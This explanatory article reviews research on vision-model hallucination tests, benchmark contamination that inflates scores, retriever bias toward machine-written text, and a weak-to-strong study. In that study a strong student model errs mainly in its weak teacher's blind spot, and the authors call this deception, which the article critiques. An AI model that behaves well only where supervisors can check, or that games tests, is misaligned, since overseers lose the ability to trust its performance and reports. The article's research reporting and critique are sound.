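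Researchers were still using POPE in September 2026. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses it alongside a new set of questions, which ask about three absent objects for every one present. On that set, a model that always answered "yes" would be right only 25 percent of the time.

### How much do leaked questions raise test scores?

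Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, measured the effect of benchmark contamination by deliberately causing it. They further trained four small open models on material from a range of benchmarks. Many benchmarks come with practice questions for training, separate from the test questions, so the team could vary how much they leaked.

| Extra training material | OpenLLaMA 3B on MMLU | LLaMA-2 7B on MMLU | LLaMA-2 7B on GSM8K |
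|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.49 | 42.95 | 12.96 |
| MMLU practice questions | 43.12 | 51.61 | 2.43 |
| Practice questions for all the benchmarks | 44.86 | 52.15 | 23.88 |
| The same, with the exact test prompts | 48.31 | 56.04 | 30.17 |
| The same, plus the test questions | 87.31 | 96.34 | 37.60 |

For comparison, LLaMA-65B scored 64.50 on MMLU without any leaked material. A model with 3 billion parameters could therefore beat one more than 20 times its size by training on the test.

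The extra training also made models worse at other tasks. LLaMA-2 7B's score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 26.83 to 8.54 after the model was trained on the practice questions for all the benchmarks. Instruction tuning afterwards reversed only part of the decline.

These conditions were extreme because the models trained only on benchmark material. In ordinary pre-training, a few leaked questions are mixed with trillions of other tokens, so the effect could be much smaller. Zhou and colleagues lacked the computing power to test that. There is some evidence of leakage in practice, though. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) examined 31 open models and concluded that many of their developers may have used benchmark data to improve the models' mathematics scores.

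### Did YuLan's exam practice count as cheating?

Zhou and Zhu also led development of the 12-billion-parameter YuLan model, which was trained on exam questions, so their warning applies to it. They left MMLU-related questions out of the final model's training data, and the YuLan-Mini team removed documents that overlapped heavily with several benchmarks.

Practice in a test's format is different from contamination because the model still has to work out the answer to a new question instead of repeating an answer it has seen. In the leak experiment, practice alone raised LLaMA-2 7B's score on C3, a Chinese multiple-choice reading test, from 37.72 to 78.10, even though the practice questions came from MMLU and were in English. As in YuLan's exam trial, the model had probably learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

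A comparison can still be unfair if only one of the models has trained on practice material. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to keep the practice sets of major benchmarks, as well as the tests, out of training data where possible. By this standard, YuLan's MMLU score is fairly reliable. Its scores on Chinese exams deserve more caution, because the practice material shared the exams' language and subjects as well as their format.

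The paper recommends the usual check for overlapping text, which looks for runs of about 13 identical words or tokens in the training data and the test. Removing the overlaps it finds would still leave any question that someone had reworded or translated.

### Would a strong model deceive a weaker teacher?

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, introduced a way to study this problem with existing models. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels the training data for a stronger one. The stronger model often outperforms the weak one, which is encouraging.

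Despite this result, the student might behave well only where the teacher can check it. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Yankai Lin's group at the school with Tencent's WeChat, looked for this problem.

The goal was to teach the student to prefer harmless answers. The team trained a weak teacher on 4,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the more harmless one. The teacher then labelled another 4,000 pairs, and the student learned from those labels. The team trained one copy of the student on this goal alone and others with a second, conflicting goal. In the "explicit" version, the student was also rewarded for favouring the harmful answer. In the more realistic "implicit" version, it also learned from 4,000 examples of helpful answers, because helpfulness sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

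The researchers then looked at the test cases that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. Their deception score is:

DS = errors caused by the conflict in the teacher's blind spot / all errors caused by the conflict

The blind spot consists of cases where the strong model gives the right answer a confidence of at least 0.75 after training on human labels, but the weak model, trained the same way, doesn't. If the conflict causes 100 new errors and 30 of them fall in the blind spot, the score is 0.3.

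In the first set of experiments, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest version of GPT-2. Scores were higher with stronger students and lower with stronger teachers. The same pattern appeared when the student received only the teacher's choice of answer, without its confidence level.

Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception. This standard is too loose, because random errors would sometimes land in the blind spot, and more often with a stronger student, whose blind spot is larger. For the one teacher they checked, the score grew faster than the blind spot. That suggests something more than chance, but it doesn't show that the student was trying to deceive anyone.

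The most serious objection is that the researchers built the conflict into the experiment. In the explicit version, the student was rewarded for harmful answers only when it already favoured them. Where the teacher had low confidence, training gave the student low confidence too, so the student could more easily shift to favouring the harmful answer and be rewarded for it. Errors would then concentrate where the teacher was unsure, without any strategy on the student's part.

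Two further experiments bear on this objection. The team trained students only on labels that were correct and confident, and the deception scores did not fall, which suggests that wrong labels are not the whole explanation. But this selection also left the students with few examples from the teacher's blind spot, so their training in harmlessness would be weakest there. The team also compared a student trained without any conflict to one trained on human labels, and again found errors in the blind spot. Yang and colleagues accept that the teacher's own mistakes could have caused these errors.

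The experiments are therefore better evidence of a weakness in supervision than of deceit. The weakness still matters, because a supervisor who checks only familiar cases would miss these errors. Having the weak model train a medium-sized one, which then trained the strongest, lowered the deception score but did not bring it to zero.

A later paper, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, takes up the idea. It applies a measure of "blind-spot deception" to four training methods and uses the models' confidence and uncertainty to analyse the errors.

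### Do search engines prefer machine-written text?

Search is the school's traditional strength, and Jun Xu's group found a fault in search systems that also affects language models. Modern search systems use neural networks called retrievers to match a query with documents by meaning. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 and ChatGPT rewrite human-written documents without changing their meaning, then ran searches on the originals and copies together. The retrievers tended to rank the machine-written copies higher, which the team called source bias.

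The researchers warned that human writing could become harder to find as machine-written text spreads, and that people could exploit the bias to promote misinformation. The bias could also make retrieval less effective at reducing hallucination if the search engine favours documents that another model wrote and nobody checked.

*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, proposed a cause. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and machine-written text usually has low perplexity because models choose likely words. The team had Llama 2 rewrite documents with varying amounts of randomness. A retriever called ANCE gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity, with correlations stronger than −0.8 on three datasets.

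The team then used a statistical method to separate the effect of perplexity from that of meaning. Perplexity had a significant negative effect in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. The method assumes that machine authorship affects a document's rank only through perplexity. This is doubtful, because the group reported in a 2023 paper that machine-written text is also more focused, which could help it match a query.

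Outside researchers have since confirmed the bias but questioned the explanation. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced it in four retrievers and then tested models at earlier stages of training. The clearest case was the retriever Contriever on a set of scientific claims. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the first result was a relevant document of each kind.

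| Contriever's training | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on search examples | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| After training on MS MARCO | 24.0 | 31.0 |

MS MARCO is a large collection of queries with relevant passages that developers commonly use to train retrievers. Before this training, the models Xion and Nejdl tested had no consistent preference between human and machine-written text, and some favoured human writing. Afterwards, they all favoured machine-written text. When the researchers measured perplexity with the retrievers themselves, it barely predicted which documents were relevant. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) extended the comparison to 13 retrievers and 14 datasets, and also pointed to training on relevance labels as a source of the bias.

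This makes the problem easier to fix, because developers can change training data more easily than a retriever's basic design. Xu's group has proposed two other fixes. One penalizes the retriever during training for preferring the machine-written copy, and the other removes the estimated effect of perplexity from each document's score. The new evidence weakens the case for the second fix, which assumes that perplexity causes the preference.

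Xu and colleagues have also studied chatbots that search the web and cite their sources. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues gave language models news articles from 2024 with left- or right-leaning labels, and found that the models consistently cited left-leaning sources more often. A reader who sees only the few sources a chatbot cites would find it hard to notice such a preference.
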